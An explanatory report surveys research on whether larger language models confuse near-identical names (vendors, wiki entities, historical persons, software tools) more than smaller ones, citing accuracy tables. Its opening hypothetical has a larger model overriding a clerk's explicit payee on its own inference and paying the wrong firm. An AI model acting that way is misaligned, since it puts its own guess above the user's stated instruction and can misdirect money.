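# Why larger language models can make more errors than smaller ones when candidates have near-identical names

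## What does it mean for a larger model to get a name wrong that a smaller one copies?

People use language models, which are programs that continue text, to choose among *candidates*, such as the suppliers on a vendor list or the files in a folder. Sometimes two candidates have *near-identical names*, which differ only in a small part such as a letter, a suffix, a number or a word in brackets. If the request already contains the right name, the model only has to *copy* it, meaning reproduce it unchanged. Larger models do better than smaller ones on most tasks, but this one might be an exception, because a larger model may do more with the request than copy from it.

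Suppose a clerk types, "Pay the March invoice from Northgate Supply Ltd." The vendor list includes both Northgate Supply Ltd and Northgate Supplies Ltd. The smaller model finds the name on the list and returns it. The larger model also takes into account the other text in its prompt, where the clerk mentioned office supplies an hour earlier and a note records that last month's payment went to Northgate Supplies Ltd. It writes a paragraph saying the clerk probably mistyped and returns Northgate Supplies Ltd, so the payment goes to the wrong firm.

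The request names a payee, so the note about last month is a *distractor*, material that looks usable but is wrong or irrelevant for the question. The conclusion the larger model draws from it is a *spurious inference*. The model's paragraph isn't necessarily stupid, since people do mistype names, and last month's payee would be a decent guess if the request had named nobody.

All of this assumes that the clerk typed the intended name. If the clerk had made a mistake, the larger model would have corrected it, and the smaller one would have paid the wrong firm. The smaller model would still have had perfect *source fidelity*, meaning that its output matched the text supplied.

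### Model size and reasoning length

*Model size* is the number of parameters in a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers don't publish this count, so a model's tier within its product family has to substitute for it. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and *reasoning length* is the number of tokens in that working. *Prior knowledge* is what the model learned in training, as opposed to what the prompt contains.

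It is easy to slide from "larger" to "reasons more", as the Northgate story just did. The two vary separately. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, ran the Qwen3 models on easy questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod, with the models' thinking mode switched off and then on:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Thinking tokens |
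|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| 8 billion | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| 235 billion | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |

From the top row to the bottom row, model size grows about 138-fold, while reasoning length grows by 7%. Turning reasoning on increases reasoning length from zero to about 1,500 tokens without changing model size. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, the larger model reasoned less than the smaller one. The 120-billion-parameter version used 154 tokens and the 20-billion-parameter version used 467, with the same accuracy of 97.1%. So an experiment that compares a large reasoning model with a small non-reasoning one changes both size and reasoning, and either could cause a difference in errors.

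*Inverse scaling* is a fall in performance as either a model's scale or the length of its reasoning grows. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, used the term for scale, and called a model "larger" if it had more training compute, whether that went into more parameters or more data. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used it for reasoning length. They also gave reasoning models more time on tasks from the contest behind the 2023 paper, on which larger models had done worse, and accuracy hardly fell. Performance on a task can evidently fall with size without falling with longer reasoning, so one would have to measure both effects for names.

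*Overthinking* can mean reasoning more than necessary or, in a stronger sense, extra reasoning that makes the answer worse. The models in the table above overthink in the mild sense. They use 1,500 tokens on a metre rod, which takes time and money, but their accuracy rises slightly. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) makes the same distinction between verbose and harmful overthinking, and only the harmful kind could explain the payment to the wrong Northgate. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes a pattern that seems similar, in which models detect early that an ill-posed question lacks a premise and then speculate at length about what the user intended. The clerk's request isn't ill-posed, so the larger model would have to treat it as if it were for this pattern to apply.

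### Three claims in one sentence

"Larger models mix up near-identical names because they overthink" is a short sentence with a lot packed into it:

- Larger models err more often than smaller ones on such items.
- The likeness of the names causes the errors.
- The reasoning before the answer produces them.

Any of these can be true without the others. Even if larger models do err more, the similar names might not be the cause. The note about last month's payment might have misled the larger model just as much if the other firm had been called Harbour Foods plc. Swapping in a dissimilar name and changing nothing else would show whether the errors go away.

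A real error shows why that control matters. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) describes a task in which models modernise Early Modern English spelling but are explicitly told to leave proper names unchanged. The best run, which was right on about 98% of items, still failed to copy "Iuppyter" and wrote "Jupiter" instead. The model was not choosing from a list that included "Jupiter", and prior knowledge of the modern spelling is enough to explain the change.

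*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) describes errors by phone agents, which are programs that operate apps on a user's behalf. One agent opened a similarly titled post before the intended one had scrolled into view. Another picked the wrong video from a personalised list, although the intended one was on the screen. Both had received the target's name explicitly. Similar names are a natural explanation for the first error but a much less obvious one for the second, and neither case compares model sizes.

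Conversely, near-identical names might cause many errors in models of every size, or mostly in small ones. In either case, the names would be causing errors, but the claim that larger models make more of them would be false.

A larger model could change the name without any written reasoning, because its prior knowledge makes the other string more probable. McKenzie and colleagues' contest included a roughly similar task, in which larger models more often corrected a sentence that they had to repeat verbatim. In that case, some reasoning might even help by giving the model a chance to check the list. Even when a bad argument precedes a wrong answer, the model might have given the same answer without the argument. Finding out whether reasoning causes the error requires running the same model on the same items with reasoning on and off.

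*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) comes closest to testing model size and reasoning together, but it doesn't test names. Hakim picked out the 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which small models beat large ones, then made the models answer briefly, and the gap shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 percentage points. Two things limit how far this result applies to names. Hakim selected the problems because small models had won on them, so some of the original gap is probably luck. And on the reading-comprehension set, where the answer depends on a supplied passage much as the clerk's answer depends on a supplied list, the gap grew slightly, from 23.5 points to 24.3.

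### Copy or infer: a small calculation

A toy model makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose that a model normally copies, and that copying gives the right candidate with accuracy *c*. In a share *r* of cases it infers what the user meant instead, and inference is right with accuracy *q*. Then

accuracy = (1 − r)c + rq

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smaller model always copies the name (r = 0) and copies it correctly 97% of the time (c = 0.97), so its accuracy is 0.97. The larger model copies more accurately (c = 0.99), but it infers the name in a fifth of cases (r = 0.2) and is right in 80% of those (q = 0.80). Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.952. Over a thousand requests, the smaller model would make 30 errors and the larger one 48, of which 8 come from copying and 40 from inference.

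So a larger model can be better at copying names and still make more errors than a smaller one, if it too often infers instead of copying. With these values of *c* and *q*, the larger model becomes less accurate than the smaller one once it infers in more than about 10.5% of cases. If it infers in a fifth of cases, it needs *q* above 0.89 to remain more accurate.

*r* is a share of cases and does not measure output length. A model can infer in one token, or write a thousand tokens and then copy.

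If the request is changed to "Pay the March invoice from Northgate, the people who do our printer paper," it no longer contains either candidate's full name to copy. A model that goes by the string alone has an even chance of picking the right firm, so c = 0.5 for both models. The smaller one scores 0.50. The larger one, with *r* and *q* as before, scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56, and would score 0.80 if it inferred every time. The larger model now does better because it sometimes infers which firm is meant, which is also why it did worse in the first comparison.

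Which model scores better overall then depends on the mix of requests. On these numbers, the larger one does better when more than about 23% of requests lack the exact name. A test set needs both exact names and vague descriptions to measure the larger model's copying errors as well as its advantage when the name is missing.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives models an ambiguous description and the names of two scientists, but not the facts that decide between them, so the model has to recall those facts. Over 2,925 questions, a higher thinking setting cut Claude's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22% and DeepSeek's from 37.23% to 10.56%. Gemini's error rate was already 2.50% on the low setting and rose slightly to 3.15% on the high one. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors. The large improvements from more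 thinking came when the prompt lacked the answer, but this comparison varies thinking effort within a model and doesn't test the effect of model size.

The toy model simplifies in several places. Models copy less reliably than one might expect, at least in bulk. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce lists of numbers exactly, and the average share of numbers copied correctly fell from 63% for lists of 100 to 7% for lists of 500. A single company name is much shorter, so a *c* near 1 is still reasonable there.

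Treating the choice as a coin toss is an idealisation too. In one task from *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), where models chose between software tools that differed only in name, four of the models took the first-listed tool in 79% to 96% of trials. This preference averages out to a coin toss if the list is shuffled each time, but with a fixed, alphabetical vendor list, these models would pick the same firm nearly every time.

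The most doubtful simplification is keeping *r* constant. A good model would copy when the exact name is there and infer when it isn't. It would then score 0.99 on the clerk's first request and 0.80 on the second, beating the smaller model on both. Some evidence suggests that larger models are better at this kind of judgement. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and attributed the larger models' advantage to better choices about when to rely on their knowledge and when to use rules of thumb. Comparing rivers is a different task from finding a name in a vendor list, but if the skill carries over, the Northgate error should become rarer as models get larger.

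### The nearest thing to a test

There seems to be no published controlled test, or documented report from practice, of a smaller model copying the right one of several near-identical names while a larger one reasons its way to a wrong one. The case for this pattern therefore rests on related evidence.

The closest test comes from the Federal Reserve, and its results are evidence against the idea that larger models make more errors with near-identical names. Banks must check customers against sanctions lists, where a harmless firm may have almost the same name as a sanctioned one. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from the US list, produced close variants of each, and had models score every pair from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to match. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should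 match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co."

The study tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families. Compared with the best conventional string-matching method, the larger models cut false matches by 92% on average and the smaller ones by 80%, and both found about 11% more of the true matches. The larger models therefore made fewer errors like the Northgate one, where one firm is taken for another. A prompt that walked the models through the comparison step by step made a negligible difference to accuracy.

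It is debatable how much this counts against the pattern. Allen and Hatfield gave each model two strings and a few worked examples, with no earlier conversation and no note about last month's payee, so the models had very little from which to draw a spurious inference. The models scored pairs and never had to choose from a list. Some of the model comparisons also mix size with generation (Claude 4 Sonnet against the older Claude 3.5 Haiku), and the study left dedicated reasoning models for future work. The result does undercut the simple version of the claim, that similarity between names is enough to make larger models err more than smaller ones.

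Evidence from practice mostly compares newer models with older ones, rather than larger with smaller, and the results are mixed. The blog post *Better Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields when they call the editing tool of the coding agent Pi, which older Claude models did not do. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a rerun of an early-2024 test of office agents, found that the best current models no longer update the wrong calendar event and almost never email the wrong address. The old address errors came from imitating a placeholder in the instructions, not from confusing similar names. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because a new generation can also differ from the last in training and reasoning habits.

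## Do larger models confuse people, places and other entities with similar names?

Sanctions screening is one case of a wider problem called *entity disambiguation*. A text contains a *mention*, such as "Mercury" in "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days." A knowledge base, which is a catalogue of people, places and things with a short description of each, has several entries for that name, including the planet, the chemical element and the singer. A program shortlists candidates, and a model chooses one.

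Larger models mostly do better than smaller models of the same family, even when the candidates have near-identical names. A few results go the other way, and differences in training or scoring could explain each of them. However, most of this research probably favors larger models, because mentions are usually shorter or vaguer than the titles in a knowledge base and the model has to infer which entity is meant. That resembles the clerk's request for "the people who do our printer paper" more than the request for Northgate Supply Ltd, which contained a full name that the model could copy.

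### Three ways to choose

Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, compare three ways of making the choice, with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters:

- The model scores each candidate alone. It reads the text together with one title and description, and the score is σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no). The two ℓ terms are the model's raw scores for answering "yes, this matches" and "no", and σ squeezes their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The highest score wins, and the model never sees two candidates side by side.
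- The model chooses directly. It sees the ten best-scoring candidates as a numbered list and outputs a number at once.
- The model reasons before choosing. It gets the same list but writes out its reasoning before the number. It does this ten times, and the most common answer wins.

The researchers trained the models for this task on Wikipedia text. They tried distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices, for the reasoning models.

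To compare reasoning with scoring, they counted *repairs*, where the scoring model was wrong and the reasoning model right, and *breaks*, where the scoring model was right and the reasoning model wrong. At 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test material | Repairs | Breaks | Accuracy, scoring alone | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entities, as in training | 2.9% | 3.0% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
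| Fan wikis, with 100 examples from each | 6.6% | 4.5% | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| Fan wikis, with no examples | 9.2% | 3.2% | 77.6% | 83.7% |

The fan wikis cover Star Trek, Lego, the card game Yu-Gi-Oh! and the fantasy setting Forgotten Realms. Reasoning introduced about as many errors as it corrected on familiar topics, but on unfamiliar topics it corrected almost three errors for every one it introduced.

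The two models disagreed mostly where the scoring model had rated its top two candidates almost equally. The fan wikis produced more of these close cases, which explains most of the extra disagreement but not which model was right more often. When Haffoudhi and colleagues reweighted the fan-wiki results to match Wikipedia's mix of close and clear cases, reasoning still corrected about twice as many answers as it changed from right to wrong.

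The bottom row of the table overstates the effect of reasoning alone because it compares a scoring model from the Qwen family with a reasoning model from Google's Gemma family. Among Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, accuracy on the fan wikis was 77.6% for scoring alone and 77.3% for choosing directly. Reasoning raised it to 78.0% with reinforcement learning and 80.9% with distillation. Reasoning therefore added about three points at most over scoring, compared with the six-point difference in the table.

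### Titles that differ only by a phrase

In 28% of the fan-wiki mentions, the right title consists of the mention plus a disambiguating phrase. The text mentions "Batman", for example, and the right entry is "Batman (Lego)". The candidates share the name and differ only in the phrase, so these are near-identical names in the sense used here. Accuracy on this group was:

| Way of choosing | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7–2 billion | 4 billion |
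|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | 69.67% | – | 75.54% |
| Choosing directly | 63.26% | 66.64% | 76.21% |
| Reasoning, after distillation | 75.57% | 80.05% | 84.28% |

At 4 billion parameters, reasoning gained 8.7 points over scoring alone when names were near-identical, compared with 4.0 points when mention and title had little in common and at most 1.2 points in the other two groups. This suggests that reasoning about near-identical names does not generally cause more errors.

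Accuracy also rises with size in every row. The bottom row switches from Qwen to Gemma after the first column, so it is a less clear test of size than the other two. But Gemma's 26-billion-parameter model, the teacher, scored higher still, at 88.78%, with only instructions and no training for this task.

Size helped the scoring models less on these titles than on others. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters added 5.9 points here, compared with 17.8 points where the mention and title had little in common. These models look at one candidate at a time, and the word "Batman" appears in every title, so matching it doesn't help a model of either size tell the candidates apart.

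The 8.7-point gain also comes from a comparison across model families. The fairest comparison available is between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The version trained to choose directly scored 76.21%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning to reason scored 79.50%, a smaller gain of 3.29 points.

### When the text contains the exact title

About 5% of the fan-wiki mentions match the right title word for word, which is the closest these tests come to copying. The advantage of size is less clear on these mentions. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma teacher got 95.4% of them right, while its 4-billion-parameter student got 98.7%. The 4-billion-parameter scoring model, which writes no reasoning, got 97.5%, but its lead over the teacher is within the margin of error.

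This somewhat resembles the Northgate error, since a large reasoning model did worse than smaller ones on names it could have copied. But only the smaller models had been trained for the task on Wikipedia. Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models of different sizes with the same training.

*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) gave models with no training for this task only instructions, a text and a shortlist of candidates from fan wikis. When the name in the text matched the title exactly, Qwen3-4B was right 79.0% of the time and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 88.4%. Both did worse than BLINK, which scored 94.3%. BLINK is a 2020 system built on a much smaller language model and trained on other fan wikis. When the title added a qualifier, as in "Batman (Lego)", BLINK fell to 75.4% and Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook it with 79.2%. Task training seems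 to matter more than size when the names match exactly, but its advantage shrinks when the title contains something that the text does not.

As with the clerk's requests, the overall score depends on the mix of exact titles and titles with an added phrase. On these wikis, titles with an added phrase are more than five times as common, so inferring raises a model's score. Exact names would be more common in a vendor list where clerks normally type the full name.

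### What a break looks like

One break from the fan-wiki test resembles the Northgate story. The Star Trek wiki page "Performers considered for DS9 roles" (DS9 is the series *Deep Space Nine*) has the mention "performers who were considered" in its opening line. The right entry is the general list, "Performers considered for Star Trek roles", and the scoring model chose it with a score of 0.961.

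The reasoning model chose "Performers considered for DS9 roles" in all ten attempts. Its stated reasons were that the general list was too broad and that the other candidate matched the page title. That title was misleading because it names the page where the mention appears, while the mention refers to something else. Haffoudhi and colleagues drew this example at random from the 106 mentions (1.6% of the total) on which the reasoning model overturned a correct choice in at least eight of ten attempts. Both models have about 4 billion parameters, so the example illustrates a spurious inference between near-identical names but is not evidence about the effect of size.

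Both models failed on another mention. In a Yu-Gi-Oh! comic, each chapter is called a "Rank", and one text says that a duel will continue "in the next Rank". The correct entry is the chapter "Rank 041". The reasoning model evaluated this entry but selected "Rank", on the grounds that the phrase must refer to a concept from the card game. The scoring model, which gives no reasoning, selected the same wrong entry with a score of 0.973. The reasoning model's output alone would therefore have made its reasoning look like the cause of the error.

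### Size and reasoning, varied separately

The LELA experiments also come close to the test that separates size from reasoning, because the researchers ran two Qwen models with their reasoning switched on and off. Average accuracy over the four fan wikis was:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.2% | 76.8% |

The larger model did better in both columns, and reasoning helped both models. The figures with reasoning come from a vote over ten attempts, but a single attempt still scored 63.5% and 71.0%. These results don't show reasoning doing more harm as models grow.

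The size of the reasoning effect depends on training. An untrained model does very badly when it has to output a number at once, but training removes most of that handicap. The version of Qwen3-4B trained to choose directly reached 77.3% on the same wikis, slightly more than the untrained 30-billion model with reasoning. This comparison doesn't show that reasoning held the larger model back, because only the smaller one had been trained for the task.

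Larger models also handled longer lists better, at least on this material. When Haffoudhi and colleagues gave the models all 64 candidates instead of a shortlist, Qwen3-4B lost 5.9 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 4.4. Magistral-Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, lost nothing. The smaller models were also more sensitive to the order of the candidates.

All of this assumes that the right candidate is on the list, but a clerk might name a firm that the company has never paid. The researchers tested a similar situation with a catalogue of job skills. For 813 of 1,824 mentions, the catalogue had no matching entry and the right answer was "none of the candidates". With one way of drawing up the shortlist, Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 8% of these cases and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 28%. Magistral-Small did so in only 5%, although it had been the best of the three on the fan wikis. The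 larger Qwen model was therefore better than the smaller one at rejecting all the candidates, but it still chose one for most of the mentions that had no match.

### Does prior knowledge mislead larger models more?

Larger models' greater prior knowledge might draw them towards the best-known entity with a given name. Two of the Wikipedia-linked test sets, both called ShadowLink, are designed to expose this by using names whose most common meaning is often the wrong one. On the harder set, always picking the most common meaning gives the right answer only 14.9% of the time. No model can score much above 57% on that set, because only about 57% of the candidate lists include the right entity.

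Haffoudhi and colleagues found the following accuracies on that set for their trained Qwen models:

| Way of choosing | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | 41.6% | – | 44.1% |
| Choosing directly | 41.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| Reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 40.7% | 42.8% | 47.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so most differences between one model size and the next could be chance. But all three methods improve with size on both sets, and on the second set the gains from the smallest model to the largest are six to eight points. The larger models evidently set the usual meaning aside more often.

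The range from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is narrow, and the researchers decline to extrapolate from it to models of 8 billion or more. The scores of untrained models with reasoning give a rough idea of how larger models perform. On the harder set, scores kept rising with size, but more slowly, from 44.8% for Qwen3-1.7B to 48.2% for Qwen3-4B and 50.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These tests involve identical names for different things, so a model has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart. They don't show what a larger model does when the text contains the exact name but the model's prior knowledge favours a slightly different one.

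### Where larger models did worse

Accuracy declines most clearly with model size on mentions in Reddit posts and comments. After distillation in which the teacher grades the student's own reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B was right on 91.9% of mentions in posts and Qwen3-4B on 81.8%. In comments, accuracy fell from 90.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 88.4% at 1.7 billion and 84.2% at 4 billion. Distillation in which the student imitates the teacher's written reasoning produced a similar decline in comments, from 92.0% to 86.5%.

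The 0.6-billion-parameter scoring model, which does not reason, was right on 95.3% of the mentions in posts. It beat a reasoning model almost seven times its size by more than 13 percentage points. The gap is too large to put down to chance, and it is the strongest evidence in this literature that something like the pattern can happen.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence about names, because nobody selected the mentions for having near-identical candidates. Size may not be the cause either. The Qwen teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 82.8% on posts and 84.8% on comments, and the 4-billion-parameter student scored almost the same. The larger student may have imitated the teacher more closely, including its errors. The Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, scored between 93% and 95% at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and showed no clear decline. Distilled models also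 write longer reasoning than reinforcement-trained ones, which could also contribute, and these results cannot separate the effect of length from the teacher's influence.

### Similar scientists with dissimilar names

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests models on pairs of scientists, but it doesn't settle whether larger models confuse people with similar names, because the paired scientists' names are not alike. The researchers took 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, deleted the names from their profiles and paired those whose fields, awards and education matched best. One pair is Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Every model failed the same ten questions at every thinking setting. Those questions include the pairs Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange and François Arago, whose names are also easy to tell apart.

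The test is still useful as a control because it shows that models relying on memory quite often confuse people whose names give them no reason to. More thinking greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek, but it only brought GPT-5.2 from 11.76% to 10.26%.

Missing knowledge explains only part of this. For each scientist, the researchers separately asked the models about the fact that decided the question. At its low thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both factual questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. The extra reasoning at the high setting reduced that figure to 2.6% by helping the model apply the facts it knew.

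At all eight model settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a bias towards famous names doesn't explain the errors either. For example, GPT-5.2 at its high setting was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and on 13.5% of the rest.

The version that supplied both profiles is closer to a vendor list, because the prompt contains the answer. DeepSeek made 99 errors (3.4%) without reasoning and none with it, and Claude went from five errors to none. No model made any errors at its high setting, so extra thinking cannot have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. But the profiles contained everything the question asked about, and the prompt had no misleading note about last month's payee.

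### Mongol names, with and without evidence

*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests models on similar names from historical sources on the Mongol world. In these sources, one ruler can appear under very different spellings, and two different people can both appear as Oghul Qaimish. Given two records, the model must decide whether they refer to the same person, or abstain.

The most informative part of the study tests the same 108 pairs under three conditions. The model is given only the names, only a short description of each person drawn from the sources, or both. Abstentions count as errors.

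| System | Names only | Descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.41% | 87.04% | 100.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.48% | 80.56% | 99.07% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.63% | 92.59% | 99.07% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.37% | 94.44% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.00% | 94.44% | 87.96% |

Adding names to the descriptions raised the accuracy of all four commercial systems by between 5.6 and 18.5 points, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B by 6.5 points. In ten cases, Qwen had correctly distinguished two people using only their descriptions, but judged them to be the same person once it saw their names. Its net loss was seven answers, so adding names also corrected three.

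Similar names seem to have misled Qwen3-8B, just as in the Northgate story, but this doesn't support the claim that larger models are more easily confused. Qwen3-8B is presumably the smallest of the five, though the developers of the commercial systems don't publish their sizes. The five systems also differ in much besides size. Ten breaks against three repairs could be chance (p = 0.09), and Chen and Zhang do not treat the drop as an established effect. The comparison does suggest that the look of a name can override better evidence in a small model too.

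Five of the pairs consist of different people with exactly the same name. Given only the names, the five systems got none of their 25 decisions right. When they also had descriptions, they got 24 right and abstained on the other. Nearly all the difference in results for these pairs came from the evidence in the prompt rather than the choice of model.

The commercial models scored far below Qwen3-8B on the names-only test because they abstained on most pairs, so the scores are not evidence of inverse scaling. On the full set of 316 pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 67.1%, GPT-5.6 Luna 6.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 4.1%. Luna and Sol abstained on about 95% of the pairs and were right on all the pairs they did decide, 19 for Luna and 13 for Sol. Qwen never abstained and was wrong on a third of the pairs.

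The two kinds of "error" have very different consequences for the clerk. A question about which Northgate the clerk meant delays the payment by a minute, whereas a guess may send the money to the wrong firm.

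## What happens when tools, packages or options have similar names?

Tools are more like the clerk's vendor list than Mongol rulers or fan wikis are. A *tool* is a program that a language model can have other software run, for example to send an email or look up the weather. To use one, the model has to write its name exactly as it appears on a list.

A developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a list of *parameters*, which are the inputs the tool accepts. *Better Models* explains that the server combines these definitions with the conversation into one long prompt. The model then writes text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, and a program outside the model reads this text and runs the tool. Because the model generates the tool's name like any other text, it can mistakenly write the name of another tool on the list or a name that isn't on the list.

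Larger models mostly make fewer of both errors. In two results they make more, but one of these disappears when the models write their calls freely, and the other concerns names that models make up when they aren't given a list.

### What Anthropic tells developers

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the post, models most often fail by choosing the wrong tool or filling in its parameters incorrectly, and similar names make both errors more likely. The paper's account of the post includes no failure rate and no comparison of models of different sizes.

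Repantis and colleagues say their theory predicts this failure. They define selectivity as log₂(P_obs / P_rand), where P_obs is the probability that the tools shown to a model include at least one useful tool, and P_rand is the probability that a random selection of the same length would. In their main example, a developer shows the model all 58 available tools. That list is certain to include the useful ones, so both probabilities are 1 and selectivity is 0. Selectivity would still be 0 if the 58 names were nothing alike. The formula doesn't account for how the model chooses from the list, so it can't explain why similar names would cause errors.

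The number of tools matters in practice, though. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool beyond 30 to 50 tools. Longer lists probably also contain more near-identical names, so it is hard to tell from experience alone whether length or similarity causes the errors.

Anthropic's advice on model size goes against the Northgate story, because it implies that smaller models are more inclined to guess. *Choosing a model*, from Anthropic's 2025 documentation, recommended the larger Opus and Sonnet models for ambiguous queries because they "seek clarification when needed". It recommended the small Haiku models for straightforward tools but warned that they "may infer missing parameters". The advice comes without published data, and it covers inputs that the user left out rather than names that the user gave.

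### Attention to the right tool

Perhaps a model picks the wrong tool because it overlooks the right one in a crowded prompt. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested this by measuring *attention*. When a language model processes a token, it draws information from earlier tokens in varying proportions, and the attention weights are those proportions. Chen added up the weights going to each tool's definition, averaged them over the model's layers and calculated

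attention margin = attention to the correct tool − mean attention to the other tools

A positive margin means that the correct tool receives more attention than the others do on average.

In one of Chen's test sets, the wrong tools are near-synonyms of the right one. They come from the same family of three, which includes tools such as `get_current_weather` and `get_weather_forecast`, and the request clearly calls for one of them. The tools are similar in function as well as in name, so the set can't show which similarity causes an error.

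The main result comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public collection of requests and tools that isn't built around similar names. Chen ran three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 300 tasks each and recorded 198 failures. In these failures, the models had rarely overlooked the correct tool. It was drawing the most attention just before the choice in 80% of them, compared with 21% expected by chance, and in about 90% it drew more attention than the tool the model wrongly chose.

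Chen then tried to repair the failures, while also counting how many correct choices each method broke:

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| List the correct tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| List the correct tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of the correct name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
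| Boost attention to the correct tool | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |

Listing the correct tool first fixed about 36 choices and broke about 36 others, for no net gain. Boosting attention fixed 180 and broke 19. In a separate experiment on two models, the boost worked best in the last quarter of the layers, and boosting only the early layers made results worse. Chen concludes that the failure is in the *readout*, the late step that turns the model's internal state into a choice.

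It is easy to read too much into the 90.9%, because the boost requires knowing the right answer in advance and a model pushed towards one definition may simply copy the name it finds there. When Chen boosted only the description, without the name, the method repaired 43.9% of the failures but turned 38.7% of the correct choices into errors. The low figures for reordering and duplication are more useful to someone with a vendor list. If they also hold for vendor lists, the model would have been attending to Northgate Supply Ltd all along, and moving the firm to the top of the list would seldom help.

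### An inverse-scaling result that depends on the scoring

Chen's 198 failures come from an artificial way of choosing a tool. Chen calculated how probable each listed name was as the start of the model's call, adjusted for the name's length, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice, without having the model write a call. When the models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time, up from 78.0%, which would be about 64 failures instead of 198.

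The method also changes which size of model looks better. These are the results for two Qwen2.5 models on the Berkeley tasks and on Seal-Tools, a second public test:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, names scored | 81.3% | 72.3% |
| Berkeley, call written freely | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Seal-Tools, names scored | 79.6% | 71.4% |
| Seal-Tools, call written freely | 89.1% | 92.9% |

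The larger model looks worse at choosing tools only in the rows with scored names, though that result repeats on a second test. In the other rows it is better, and much better when the parameters have to be right too, with 66.7% of its freely written Berkeley calls fully correct compared with 27.7% for the smaller model. The scoring method takes a model out of its usual format for writing calls, which may handicap the larger model more. Future claims that larger models mix up names should therefore rest on names the models actually wrote.

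The near-synonym set gives little support to the idea that similar tools confuse larger models. Qwen2.5-3B chose the right tool in 98% of 480 trials, and Llama-3.1-8B failed only about twice. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did beat the 1.5-billion version, 71% to 57%, but models with 3 billion or more parameters made very few errors.

Chen also found that, in ten models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, boosting attention to a tool made the model more likely to choose it, and reducing attention made it less likely. The experiment doesn't compare how often these models err without these changes to attention, so it doesn't show whether larger ones err more. It also doesn't test written reasoning. Qwen3-8B, the only model for which Chen mentions a thinking mode, ran with that mode off.

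### When only the names differ

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* tests the effect of names separately from functions, which isn't possible with Chen's near-synonyms. The candidates in each trial do the same job and differ in only one item, such as the name, description or parameters. The pairs of names include `send_email` and `send_gmail`, `create_issue` and `create_github_issue`, and `create_pull_request` and `create_pr`. Five models from different companies chose among these tools for 50 requests per task, with thinking off or set to a minimum.

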